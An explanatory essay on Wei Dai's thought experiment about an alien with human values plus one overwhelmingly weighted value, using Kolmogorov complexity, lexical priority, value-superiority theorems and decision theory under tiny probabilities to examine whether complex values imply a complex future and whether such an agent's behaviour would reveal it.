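# An agent that would trade every other value for one, and whether human values are like that

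## What is the thought experiment, and what does it refute?

Complexity of value is the thesis that the things human beings care about cannot be reduced to one simple rule, or to a few. It comes from the literature on the goals of artificial intelligence, where it is mostly used to warn that anyone who tries to write down in a line or two what a very powerful machine should bring about will probably write down the wrong thing. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, discussed the thesis in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), written for LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. He accepted it but attacked a conclusion he thought his fellow readers were drawing from it. He argued mainly through a short thought experiment about an alien who has every value of a typical human being and one more.

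### Values and their complexity

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. Most people want money only for what it buys, so money is not a terminal value for them, whereas friendship usually is. The philosopher William Frankena drew up one of the fullest lists of such values in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reproduces it. The list includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. It ends with "etc.", which an older LessWrong wiki entry called the tricky part because it may cover a great many more values.

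The list could be shorter if some of its entries were only means to others. Perhaps people want freedom only because it makes them happier. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests testing such proposals by looking for another way to reach the supposed end. An agent that cares only about happiness and has little power may well give people a bit more freedom, since that does make them happier. With enough power, it could instead make a vast number of brains and set each of them to maximum happiness, without needing to give anyone freedom. Anyone who thinks this outcome lacks something wants freedom for more than the happiness it brings. The older wiki entry suggests one possible explanation for why human values are like this. Natural selection may have turned many separate pressures on our ancestors into as many separate drives, which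 need not reduce to one another.

Those brains come close to what Dai calls orgasmium, hypothetical matter that produces as much pleasure as possible and nothing else. (Later writers often prefer "hedonium", which Carl Shulman introduced in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*.) Orgasmium normally appears in a cautionary tale. In the version in LessWrong's current entry, a machine told to maximise happiness fills the universe with orgasmium, and people who find this a bad result take it as evidence that they want other things besides happiness.

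To say how complex a set of values is, one needs something to measure. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest full description of a thing. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, illustrates it with two strings of 64 binary digits. One alternates between 0 and 1 all the way along, and the words "32 repetitions of '01'" describe it completely. The other is a jumble that presumably has no description shorter than itself. In symbols,

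K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program that makes it print x, and ℓ(p) is the length of that program in bits. A different choice of computer changes K by no more than a constant.

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity (K). A short program that prints an object proves that the object is simple, but no general method proves that an object is complex. So nobody has measured complexity of value, read as a claim about K. Arbital concedes that no central demonstration rules out every proposed simplification. The case for complexity of value rests on the record of failed attempts to simplify value, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, and on the mathematical fact that most long strings do not compress.

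Fragility of value is the related thesis that leaving out or slightly altering one part of human values can remove most of what makes a future good.

### The alien

Dai imagines an alien who has the values of a typical human being, meaning Frankena's list and whatever the "etc." covers, plus one more. The alien wants to fill the universe with orgasmium, and he ranks this orders of magnitude above everything else he wants. For now he can neither make orgasmium nor reach the stars, so the wish has almost no effect on his decisions, and he spends his days on friends, work and music like anybody else. Dai calls him "largely indistinguishable from a normal human being". Then the alien passes his values on to a superintelligent AI. Orgasmium is now feasible on the largest scale, the AI acts on the ranking it has inherited, and the future of the universe turns out, in Dai's words, "rather simple".

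Suppose, using invented numbers, that the alien's ordinary human values are worth 1 to him when fully satisfied, and that orgasmium is worth 1,000,000 times the fraction of the universe it fills. While that fraction stays at zero whatever he does, his options differ only in how well they serve his human values, so he chooses as a human would. Once a machine can push the fraction close to one, his human values make almost no difference to the total.

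The alien gives his machine all of his values, and the machine makes no error, but it still fills the universe with orgasmium because that is what he wants most. This differs from the cautionary tale about the happiness machine, in which somebody wrote down one value and forgot the others.

### Three inferences that fail

Dai aims the story at the step from complex values to a complex future. He saw a tendency at LessWrong to assume that if an agent takes over human values whole, with nothing simplified or left out, the future it makes is bound to be as complex as they are. For the alien to count against that assumption his values have to be complex, and a reader may doubt that they are. If orgasmium matters to him so much, why not call him a simple hedonist and be done? The trouble is that this description gets nearly everything he has ever done wrong. There is also a short argument from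 the mathematics. Hutter lists the rule that a computation cannot add much information to its input:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), up to a constant.

The instruction "strike out the orgasmium term" turns the alien's utility function into that of a typical human. Human values can therefore be more complex than the alien's by at most the length of that short instruction, so if human values are complex, the alien's are too.

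For the alien, a simple objective can also preserve nearly all of the value. Suppose that his machine inherits only the orgasmium term. With the numbers above, it secures 1,000,000 out of a total that cannot exceed 1,000,001, so omitting every human value loses less than one part in a million by the alien's own standards. Most long strings do not compress, which gives a reason to think that a long specification of values has no short equivalent. But this does not determine which outcome the specification ranks highest, and that outcome may be very easy to describe.

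The alien would lose little if he lost everything on Frankena's list, but his values are still fragile to a mistake about orgasmium. Arbital describes a machine that has learned everything about a life well lived except that someone conscious must be there to experience it. The same mistake in the alien's case would fill the universe with matter that feels nothing and leave him with practically none of what he wanted. The arithmetic also assumes that his values are additive. Dai mentions this condition himself, noting that a value that multiplied the others would have to go into the alien's machine too.

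The thought experiment also refutes a last inference, from human-like conduct to human-like wishes for the far future. Neighbours who had watched the alien for decades could predict very well what he would do with a free afternoon or an inheritance, but not what he would do with a galaxy. They would naturally extend the pattern they had seen, and they would be wrong. More observation of the same kind would not have corrected them, because his choices showed only how he ranked the things he could bring about, and orgasmium on a cosmic scale was never one of those things.

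### Would a universe of orgasmium be simple?

In the comments under Dai's post, a reader called Tim objected to the word "simple". He said that filling the universe with orgasmium would take travel between galaxies, the farming of stars, molecular nanotechnology, mastery of nuclear fusion and the conquest of any civilisation in the way. "How is any of that that 'simple'?" he asked. He thought the forum's members made a more important mistake in the other direction, by tending to assume that a complex outcome must come from complex values. His counterexample was the goal of having as many offspring as possible, which takes a few words to state and has led to immense diversity.

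Another commenter replied that Tim was confusing complexity with difficulty. In the technical sense a thing is complex if it takes a lot of information to specify, and a long and arduous history may take very little. Suppose that there is a finite set S of possible outcomes and a utility function u. A program can go through the outcomes one by one, compute u for each, and print the one that scores highest. It needs a description of S, a description of u and a few fixed lines of code, so for the best outcome x*

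K(x*) ≤ K(S) + K(u) + c.

If S and u are both simple, meaning that they have short descriptions, x* is simple too, however much engineering it contains. This holds even for the four-colour theorem, which was raised as a counterexample because it is easy to state but its only known proofs are very complicated. At least one proof has a short description, because a universal proof-searching program, given the statement of the theorem, would print a proof.

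Tim did win a concession with the example "Find a root of y = sin(x)", a simple problem with infinitely many solutions. Most of them are enormous multiples of π with no pattern, which take a great deal of information to write down. The other commenter withdrew his claim that simple problems have no complex solutions and claimed instead that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions. Under this narrower claim, an agent with a simple goal could still reach a complex solution. Tim also remarked that a real galaxy-conquering civilisation would take much of its detail from the galaxy it conquered. In the inequality, S is then the set of outcomes reachable from the actual arrangement of the stars, and K(S) may be very large.

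Tim's instinct has more support than the exchange brought out. Hutter describes Leonid Levin's variant of the measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If an outcome takes n bits to write out in full, the search program may have to search 2ⁿ outcomes, and the logarithm of 2ⁿ is n. It then scores no better than a program that contains the outcome written out in full. So the argument that made the conquest of the galaxies look simple depends on ignoring running time. But the finished universe of orgasmium is simple on either measure, because a short program can print it quickly by repeating one pattern.

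Whether the outcome is complex therefore depends on what one counts as the outcome. Tim may be right if it is the whole history, including every starship and fusion plant, but he is wrong if it is the state the alien was after. A third commenter argued for the latter reading by imagining a button that turns everything into orgasmium at once, without any technology. Tim dismissed this as a fantasy, which it is, but it isolates the point, because the alien would press the button and lose nothing it values. The same commenter observed that human morality cares about the complexity of conscious minds and their societies, and that few people would value an unconscious optimiser's machinery for its own sake. Intricate machinery would not reassure someone who fears that the future will be empty. Tim's general point that simple goals can have complex results does not count against Dai either, since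 Dai's post says in passing that simple values need not lead to simple outcomes.

The invented numbers reveal a harder problem with the word "simple". Suppose orgasmium is worth 1,000,000 times the fraction of the universe it fills. Setting aside a billionth of the universe for friendship, music and the alien's other human values then loses him 0.001, and gains him almost 1 if that is enough room to satisfy those values nearly in full. A faithful machine would therefore set that space aside, and the universe would be uniform except for one small, very complicated region, so its shortest description would be long. The outcome is simple in the strict sense only if a universe completely filled with orgasmium is worth the million and anything less is worth nothing. Dai's wording allows either reading. On both, the future is nothing like what an observer of the alien's ordinary life would have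 expected, and the orgasmium objective alone would have served him almost perfectly.

### From the alien to human beings

The thought experiment does not refute the complexity of value as Dai states it. He says he does not think people at LessWrong overestimate the complexity of human values, and the alien's values are as complex as anyone's. Arbital's version of the thesis is more demanding, and is true only if no reliably knowable, simple specification of a machine's preferences would achieve enough of the possible value. The alien meets Dai's version and, provided that he can specify orgasmium correctly, fails Arbital's. People usually claim both that our values do not reduce to something simple and that nothing simple would satisfy them. The second claim follows from the first only with the further premise that no simple value among ours outweighs the rest as orgasmium does for the alien.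 The story gives no reason to think this premise is false of human beings, but it does show that the premise needs an argument.

The thought experiment also isn't evidence about what humans want, because Dai made the alien up. The choice of pleasure was incidental, since an alien that most wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would refute the same three inferences.

Dai stipulates that the alien knows what he wants most, which gives the alien a large advantage over any human reader. Dai is much less sure about himself. He writes that if we were rational agents with perfect knowledge of our preferences, we would already know whether a few of our values would decide the shape of the far future, and we could picture the universe we would make. He found himself uncertain about both. He thinks the case is relevant to people because he conjectures that few human values keep growing with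 the resources available. From this he tentatively suggests that a machine with only those few values might get us almost all of what we desire.

One of the 2010 commenters doubted that human values come in the form this requires. He thought we perceive our preferences only vaguely, and that the separate "values" we think we see are a product of that vagueness. In his view, some of them govern how others should combine, so our preferences can't be cleanly divided into parts that add or multiply. This makes it harder to compare people with the alien, because nobody can identify a term in human preferences and work out what would happen if it were removed or multiplied by a million. The objection doesn't affect the alien itself, since Dai defined its extra value as separate.

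## In what ways can one value dominate many?

Dai's alien has all the ordinary human wants and one more that counts for far more than the rest together. One value can also dominate many in other ways. In reduction, the other values are only means to it. In lexical priority, it takes absolute precedence, so no amount of the others makes up for losing any of it. A scalable value can also dominate satiable ones, which a limited amount of resources meets almost completely. The scalable value may matter little at first, but it keeps growing after the others have levelled off.

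These structures are easy to confuse because any of them can end in a universe devoted almost entirely to one thing. They differ in what happens to the other values along the way, and in how much an agent would lose if somebody left those values out.

### Four formulas

Let d be the amount of the dominant value in an outcome, and let h measure how well the outcome serves everything else the agent seems to care about. Under reduction,

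U = d.

Here h has dropped out, so friendship and music matter to the agent only so far as they raise d. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, thought that we prove a thing good by showing that it is a means to something people already accept as good, as medicine is a means to health. To test for reduction, one can hold d fixed and vary the rest, because an agent whose values reduce to d will not care about the difference. Dai's alien would care, because even when nothing he does can produce orgasmium, he prefers an evening with friends to an evening alone, and he wants it for its own sake.

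Under lexical priority, the agent compares two outcomes o and o′ as one compares two words in a dictionary:

o is better than o′ if d(o) > d(o′), or if d(o) = d(o′) and h(o) > h(o′).

The other values are still terminal values, but they only break ties. With a heavy weight, by contrast, there is an exchange rate:

U = h + W·d, where W is very large.

The agent will give up one unit of h for any gain in d greater than 1/W, and for nothing smaller. For a scalable value among satiable ones, the formula has to mention resources. If x is the amount spent on the satiable values and y the amount spent on the scalable one,

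U = s(x) + c·y,

where s rises quickly and then flattens out. The constant c can be tiny.

The alien gives one value far more weight than his human values, but the ratio is finite, as Dai's "orders of magnitude" implies. At the earlier invented ratio of a million to one, he would sacrifice his whole ordinary life to a plan only if it had better than a one-in-a-million chance of filling the universe. If that value had lexical priority instead, he would make the sacrifice for any chance at all. Since almost any choice might slightly shift the odds of some distant event, his human values would then hardly ever affect his choices, and he could not pass for human.

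Dai's worry about human beings concerns a scalable value, meaning one that keeps growing with resources. He does not suggest that people secretly want one thing a million times more than the rest. He conjectures that few human values are scalable. If he is right, those few would determine how the resources left over from the other values are used. A person with such values could sincerely have put friendship ahead of the scalable value in every choice she had ever faced.

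### A worked example

Suppose an agent has R units of resources to divide between two values. She spends x on friendship and y on something that never levels off, such as adding to the number of happy beings, and her utility is

U = x/(1 + x) + 0.0001y, with x + y = R.

Her first unit adds 0.5 if she spends it on friendship, 5,000 times the 0.0001 it adds if she spends it on happy beings. But the friendship term never reaches 1, and each further unit adds less to it than the one before. The term grows at a rate of 1/(1 + x)², which falls to 0.0001 when x = 99. So she spends everything on friendship up to R = 99, and every further unit on happy beings.

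At R = 1,000,000 she still spends 99 on friendship, which contributes 0.99 to her utility, and spends the other 999,901 on happy beings, which contribute 99.99. Happy beings received nothing at R = 99, but now they take 99.99% of her resources and supply about 99% of her utility, with no loss to her friendships. An agent who weighted happy beings heavily, and whose utility from friendship did not level off, would have spent everything on happy beings from the first unit.

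A smaller constant c delays the change but doesn't prevent it, because she starts spending on y once x reaches 1/√c − 1. If c were 10⁻¹² instead of 0.0001, she would spend the first 999,999 units on friendship.

The result depends heavily on how the two curves bend. Replace both terms with natural logarithms, which grow more and more slowly but have no ceiling:

U = ln(1 + x) + 0.0001 ln(1 + y).

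Now the allocation at R = 1,000,000 is almost exactly reversed, with 999,901 going to friendship and 99 to happy beings. Both values keep growing as resources increase, but their returns diminish in the same way, so the weights determine the allocation. It is therefore not enough for a value to keep growing with resources; its returns must also fall off more slowly than those of its rivals.

In a mixed case, friendship still contributes x/(1 + x) to the agent's utility, but the happy beings contribute 0.0001 ln(1 + y). If she has a million units to divide, she gives about 905,000 to the happy beings, yet they supply only slightly more than 0.1% of her utility. The other 95,000 units bring friendship so close to its maximum that the rest add more utility when they go to the happy beings, despite their very small weight. Someone who looked only at how she used her resources would badly misjudge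 what she cared about.

The two terms in the original example might also multiply:

U = x/(1 + x) × 0.0001y.

The constant 0.0001 now scales every option equally, so it has no effect on her choices. A heavy weight therefore cannot make one value dominate in a product. The best choice is x = √(R + 1) − 1. The table compares the two agents.

| Resources R | x if the terms add | y if they add | x if they multiply | y if they multiply |
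|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| 9,999 | 99 | 9,900 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 999,901 | about 999 | about 999,001 |

With few resources the agents behave differently, since only the second spends anything on y at R = 99. With a million units they make nearly the same universe, and even the agent whose values multiply gives friendship (x) only about a tenth of one per cent. But without that small share, her total would be zero. For the agent whose values add, losing it would reduce the total by less than one per cent. An agent can therefore give almost all its resources to one value while another remains essential to it.

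### Higher pleasures and venial sins

Philosophers have mostly discussed dominance in the form of lexical priority or something close to it. Mill held that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, and he proposed to identify them by asking people who know both kinds. If these people would not give up one pleasure for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of", its quality outweighs the other's quantity. The closing words limit the comparison to amounts that a human being could actually enjoy, so the judges would give the same answers whether the higher pleasure had lexical priority or only a large finite weight.

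John Henry Newman ranked the good of souls above any amount of worldly welfare in *The Social State of Catholic Countries*, a lecture to Anglicans whom he hoped to convert. He told them that the Catholic Church would think it better for everyone on earth to starve to death in agony than for one soul to commit a single venial sin, such as telling a harmless lie or stealing a farthing. It would rather save one bandit in Calabria than build a hundred railway lines across Italy, "except so far as" the railways served some spiritual good. This exception is consistent with the ranking, because prosperity can still matter as a means to spiritual good. Newman also insisted that the Church had brought the world countless worldly benefits, so even someone with this ranking need not appear indifferent to ordinary welfare.

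A dominant value can also be the avoidance of something bad. Simon Knutsson's introductory essay on lexicality covers rankings among goods, among bads, and rankings that put bads above goods. He observes that such views are one route to an ethics focused on suffering.

Lexical priority conflicts with one axiom of the standard theory of rational choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises the expected value of some utility function if her preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms. A lexical ranking can be complete and transitive, and it can respect the rule that mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries leaves their order unchanged. But it violates continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which B is exactly as good as a lottery that gives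 A with probability p and C otherwise.

An example in the spirit of Newman's lecture has three outcomes. In A nobody sins and the country is rich, in B nobody sins and the country is poor, and in C one person tells a lie and the country is rich. A is better than B, and B is better than C. A lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is worse than B for every p below 1, because it carries some risk of the lie. At p = 1 the lottery is A, which is better than B. The lottery goes from worse than B to better than B without ever being equally good, so no single number attached to each outcome can represent the ranking. Each outcome needs a pair of numbers, and the second counts only when the first are equal.

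A defender of lexical priority can reply that continuity is false when the stakes are so unequal. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) formulates a weaker axiom that is harder to reject, "Continuity for Easy Cases", which applies only to three outcomes of which each is slightly worse than the one before. But if a chain of such small steps leads from A to C, the weaker axiom and the other standard axioms together bring back the full result. One can replace each outcome in the chain with a lottery on its neighbours, then replace those neighbours in turn, and end with a lottery on the two extremes. So the defender has to find a sharp break somewhere in the chain. Newman might have accepted this, since his theology treats the difference between a wilful untruth and an honest mistake as decisive. A believer in higher pleasures has no such obvious place to put the break.

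### Enough of one thing, and any amount of another

In 1986, James Griffin separated two claims that people tend to blur when they talk about higher goods. The first, which he called trumping, is that any amount of the higher good, however small, outranks any amount of the lower. The second, which he called discontinuity, is that *enough* of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower. He thought, for example, that fifty years at a very high level of well-being outrank any number of years at a level barely worth living. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) rename the two relations strong and weak superiority and define them for objects that one can add together. An object e is strongly superior to e′ if a single e is better than any number of e′-objects. It is weakly superior if some fixed quantity of e-objects beats every collection of e′-objects, however large.

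The agent with the additive values above has a weakly superior value. Ten thousand units spent on happy beings are worth 1 to her, which is more than any amount spent on friendship, even though a single unit spent on friendship is worth far more to her than a single unit spent on happy beings. She breaks no axiom of expected utility, and her utility function assigns no infinite values.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz argue, against the Mill interpreter Jonathan Riley, that a higher pleasure can be better than any amount of a lower one without having infinite value. Riley thought higher pleasures must either exchange for lower ones at some finite rate or be infinitely better. He would be right if each additional unit of a lower pleasure added as much value as the last, because enough units would then match any finite good. But if the additions shrink fast enough, their total stays below some limit,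 and a good of finite value can exceed that limit. Franz Brentano had already suggested in 1907 that a class of goods might increase without end and never exceed a given finite good.

Superiority of either kind has an awkward consequence when a series of small steps connects the two goods. Derek Parfit held that a century of ecstasy would be a better life than an eternity in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Suppose a long series of experiences runs from ecstasy to muzak, each very slightly less good than the one before. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first item is weakly superior to the last, some item in the series must be weakly superior to the one after it, so that enough of one pleasure outranks any amount of another that is almost as good.

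To prove this, suppose that m units of ecstasy are better than any amount of muzak, and consider any item in between, such as good coffee. If ecstasy is not weakly superior to coffee, then some amount of coffee is at least as good as those m units of ecstasy, and therefore better than any amount of muzak. So either ecstasy is weakly superior to coffee or coffee is weakly superior to muzak. Repeating this reasoning on the shorter stretch where weak superiority holds eventually gives two neighbours in the series, one weakly superior to the other. The proof requires only transitivity and the assumption that any two items can be compared.

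Strong superiority behaves differently. Suppose three objects are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further copy of an object adds half as much as the previous copy. Any number of copies of the third object is worth less than 4, so the first object, at 5, is strongly superior to it. But the first is not strongly superior to the second, whose copies approach 6, and the second, at 3, is not strongly superior to the third, whose copies approach 4. Each is only weakly superior to the next, since two copies of the first are worth 7.5, which is more than 6, and two of the second are worth 4.5, which is more than 4. An earlier article, *Millian superiorities*, concludes that small steps can cross a radical gap when the gap is strong superiority, but not when it is weak superiority.

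The example separates weak superiority from strong superiority only because the worth of an object depends on what is already there. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, assumes instead that replacing a worse part with a better one never makes a whole worse. He proves that weak superiority then implies strong superiority, so a chain from a superior good to an inferior one must contain a strong jump as well as a weak one. Karsten Klint Jensen had already shown the collapse under a stricter condition, and Cato argues that it rules out combining discontinuity with simple addition, as Griffin had hoped to do. The theorem does not apply to the agent with satiable friendships because her values violate its assumption. One unit of friendship alone is better for her than one unit of the other value alone, but if she already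 has a hundred units of friendship, swapping a unit of the other value for another unit of friendship makes her worse off.

How damaging is the jump between neighbours? Arrhenius and Rabinowicz leave two responses open. One can conclude that no good is superior to another wherever a smooth chain connects them, or one can conclude that superiority is a less radical difference than it sounds. For pleasures that differ only slightly in intensity they find the jump counterintuitive, which tells against ranking orgasmium above milder pleasures in this way. For scalable values the jump looks harmless. Compare 0.0001y with a rival that is practically identical but has a ceiling of 100 billion:

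0.0001y / (1 + y/10¹⁵).

Up to a million units, the two values differ by about one part in a billion. The one without a ceiling is still weakly superior, because enough of it will exceed 100 billion. So one value can be weakly superior to another even if nobody could tell them apart at any scale they had experienced.

### Can one pull values apart at all?

These formulas treat the heavy weight and the scalable value as separate terms, so they assume the "clean decomposition" of preferences that the commenter under *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* rejected.

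Decision analysts, who advise on choices between options with several attributes, have a precise version of the question. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, illustrates it with the choice of a flat by size, location and cost. Weighing up the pros and cons suggests scoring each attribute and adding the scores. Adding is legitimate if the attributes satisfy mutual preferential independence, which means that the way a person trades some of them against each other does not depend on the level of the rest. If she would pay another hundred pounds a month for an extra room in the city centre, she would pay the same for it in the suburbs. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), an exchange between two analysts, Smith asks whether this condition is enough for an additive value function, and Dyer agrees that it is. (Strictly, the result needs at least three attributes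 and some technical assumptions.)

A product passes this test, as a sum does, because taking logarithms turns it into a sum without changing the ranking of outcomes, as long as no factor is zero. The commenter must therefore mean something stronger, that the trade-offs between some human values shift with the level of others. For example, most people think an hour of pleasure improves a life unless it is pleasure in somebody's torture, so how much knowledge they would trade for the pleasure depends on what the pleasure is about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz remark that philosophers since G. E. Moore have been familiar with the general idea that a whole may differ in value from the sum of its parts.

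Grouping interacting values together can often repair such failures. Innocent pleasure may trade against knowledge at a steady rate even though pleasure as such does not. Similarly, the parts of a good life may interact with one another while the values of separate lives add up. The number of good lives would then be a scalable value that includes most of Frankena's list. The objection doesn't rule this out, but it undermines the expectation that a scalable value will be simple.

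The commenter also offered no evidence that human preferences fail the test. *Preference Conditions for Multiattribute Value Functions* describes a procedure for checking whether the conditions for a simple formula hold. Such checks rely on a person's answers about trade-offs she can understand, and a formula that fits her choices between flats may not fit her choices between galaxies. Dyer warns that an analyst who scores each attribute separately, without asking about explicit trade-offs, implicitly assumes that people can judge how strongly they prefer one level of an attribute to another. A list of weights may partly reflect how the analyst asked the questions.

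We should also expect values to look separable when they are not, because almost any smooth utility function behaves like a weighted sum for small changes. The agent whose values multiply has 9 units of friendship and 90 of the other value when R = 99, and near that point one unit of either is worth the same to her. An observer who saw only small adjustments would infer a sum with equal weights and conclude that she could swap one for the other without loss. But if he replaced all 9 units of friendship with 9 more of the other value, her utility would fall to zero. This supports the commenter's suspicion that the separate values we seem to find in ourselves partly reflect how we look for them.

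Part of Dai's conjecture survives all this, because one can state it without dividing values into separate terms. For any ranking of outcomes, one can ask whether the best use of R units of resources goes almost entirely to one kind of thing as R grows. It does for the product in the worked example, and it might for a preference that no formula divides neatly. The step from there to a machine that has only the values that scale needs further argument. The machine would also need every value that multiplies them, and if the commenter is right, nobody knows how to list those values.

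## Would such an agent's behaviour give it away?

Dai's alien passes for human as long as nothing he does can change the probability of orgasmium. But few things are out of reach in that strict sense, and a goal worth a million times the rest of a life should affect what someone does even when his chance of reaching it is very small. So whether the alien passes depends on what he thinks his chances are and how much weight he gives small ones.

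### Options he never had

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference that Paul Samuelson made famous. If a shopper chooses rationally and buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money, she likes the apples at least as much. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that this approximation often works, but warn that people who miss a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it.

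Even with perfectly rational choosers the method has a limit. Suppose an observer records a series of menus B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and the option cᵢ that somebody picked from each. A utility function u fits the record if

u(cᵢ) ≥ u(b) for every option b in Bᵢ.

An option that was never on a menu appears in none of these inequalities, so the observer can assign it any utility, even a million or minus a million, and u will fit exactly as well as before. An animal that compulsively stimulates its own brain reveals its preference by pressing a lever, but the alien has no comparable option that would reveal its own.

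Observers also make mistakes about which options were available. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people travel, gives the example of someone who seems to prefer staying at home but may have children to look after, no transport she can use, or nowhere to go.

### One chance in a million

At the invented ratio of a million to one, an alien who maximises expected utility should give up his human life for anything that raises the probability of orgasmium by more than one in a million. If that life consists of 20,000 equally good evenings, he should give up any evening in which work would raise the probability by more than one in twenty billion. An alien living when people are trying to build very powerful machines could easily believe that each evening's work makes that much difference, and he would then never spend an evening with friends.

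The alien might still look human to a casual observer, because money, health, allies and technical knowledge are useful for almost any ambition. His neighbours would take him for an obsessive engineer. But Dai describes someone with ordinary human attachments, and the alien would neglect all of them.

Dai can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a smaller weight. He wrote only that orgasmium matters "orders of magnitude" more, which a ratio of a thousand would satisfy. At that ratio the alien gives up his life only for an increase of more than one in a thousand, and an evening only for more than one in twenty million. This makes the alien much harder to detect, though a machine with his values would still fill nearly the whole universe with orgasmium.

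Scalable values, however, should affect an agent's behaviour even when the chance of winning vast resources is tiny. The agent in the two-value example, whose utility was x/(1 + x) + 0.0001y, gives happy beings a tiny weight per unit. But 10²⁰ units of resources would be worth about 10¹⁶ to her, so she should give up every friendship for anything better than one chance in 10¹⁶. The more resources she could win, the smaller the chance she should accept. Hardly anybody lives like this, which is some evidence against the idea that people are expected-utility maximisers with an additive value that never levels off, though it does not tell us which part of the idea is wrong.

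### Should he follow small probabilities?

Perhaps a sensible alien would ignore such remote chances. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to defend ignoring them without accepting other implausible conclusions. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

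Beckstead and Thomas prove that nobody can rank such prospects without accepting something unpalatable. On a reckless ranking, any sure good, however large, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. On a timid ranking, a very slight drop in probability sometimes outweighs any increase in the prize. Anyone who wants to avoid both has to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

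An agent that ranks prospects by expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. Without a limit, for any sure payoff and any probability p, some prize is worth more than 1/p times as much, so a chance p of winning it has a higher expected value than the sure payoff. The agent with the two-value utility function is therefore reckless. The alien isn't, strictly speaking, because his utility can never exceed 1,000,001 and he would refuse to stake his life on one chance in ten million.

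One way to be timid is to ignore small probabilities altogether, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the simple form of this policy makes no sense, because any outcome can be divided into variants so specific that each falls below the threshold. In their better version, which they call tail discounting, a payoff only breaks ties if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold. An alien with a threshold of one in 10,000 would live as a human at one chance in 20,000. In the version they formalise, he would give up everything once his chance exceeded one in 10,000 by about one in a million, with no gradual change beforehand to warn his neighbours.

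Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity in general. Their argument starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change makes a successful rescue save ten times as many people, except that one success in a hundred saves only 999. This seems clearly better. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten again and lowers the smaller one by one. After a thousand changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and otherwise nobody is saved. Someone who prefers the original 10% chance must reject at least one of the thousand changes.

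*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that people who refuse to pursue tiny chances of vast value must let their rankings depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Harris's *Summary* illustrates the choice with a £1,500 donation that could either buy mosquito nets and very probably save a life, or support a project, probably physically impossible, to preserve valuable life indefinitely in computer simulations of brains. The alien faces the same choice whenever he has money to spare.

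Recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with plausible principles of dominance, and they argue that it leads to preferring any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff that is certain. So an alien who goes out with his friends instead of pursuing a one-in-a-million plan is not clearly making a mistake. Whether he is mistaken hardly matters for detecting him, because his neighbours only see him decline a long shot. They can't tell whether he doesn't want the prize, thinks his chance is smaller than they do, or ignores chances that small.

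### A gamble at better odds

A gamble with ordinary probabilities avoids most of this. Take the agent with the two-value utility function when she holds 99 units of resources, all of which she spends on friendship. Offer her a bet that leaves her with a million units if she wins and nothing if she loses. Her utility is 0.99 now, would be about 101 after a win, and would be 0 after a loss. She should accept if

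p × 100.98 > 0.99,

that is, at any probability above about 1%. An agent who cares only about friendship, with utility x/(1 + x), goes from 0.99 to 0.999999 if she wins. She should demand a probability of about 99%. Until the offer came, both had spent everything they owned on friendship and nobody could have told them apart.

The same bet distinguishes other agents from the previous section.

| Utility function | Utility at R = 99 | Utility at R = 1,000,000 | Lowest acceptable chance |
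|---|---|---|---|
| x/(1 + x) | 0.99 | 0.999999 | about 99% |
| ln(1 + x) + 0.0001 ln(1 + y) | 4.61 | 13.82 | about 33% |
| x/(1 + x) + 0.0001y | 0.99 | 100.98 | about 1% |
| x/(1 + x) × 0.0001y | 0.0081 | 99.8 | about 0.008% |

These thresholds show how fast each agent's total utility grows with resources, but not which value is responsible. Restricting the prize can show that. If the winner may spend the million units only on happy beings, the agent whose values add still accepts at odds of about 1%, because losing her friendships lowers her utility by less than one unit. All the others refuse at any odds. The agent whose values multiply was the most willing to gamble in the table, but a prize that leaves her without friends is worth nothing to her. So a well-chosen set of bets could show whether a dominant value adds to the others or multiplies them, which small adjustments could not.

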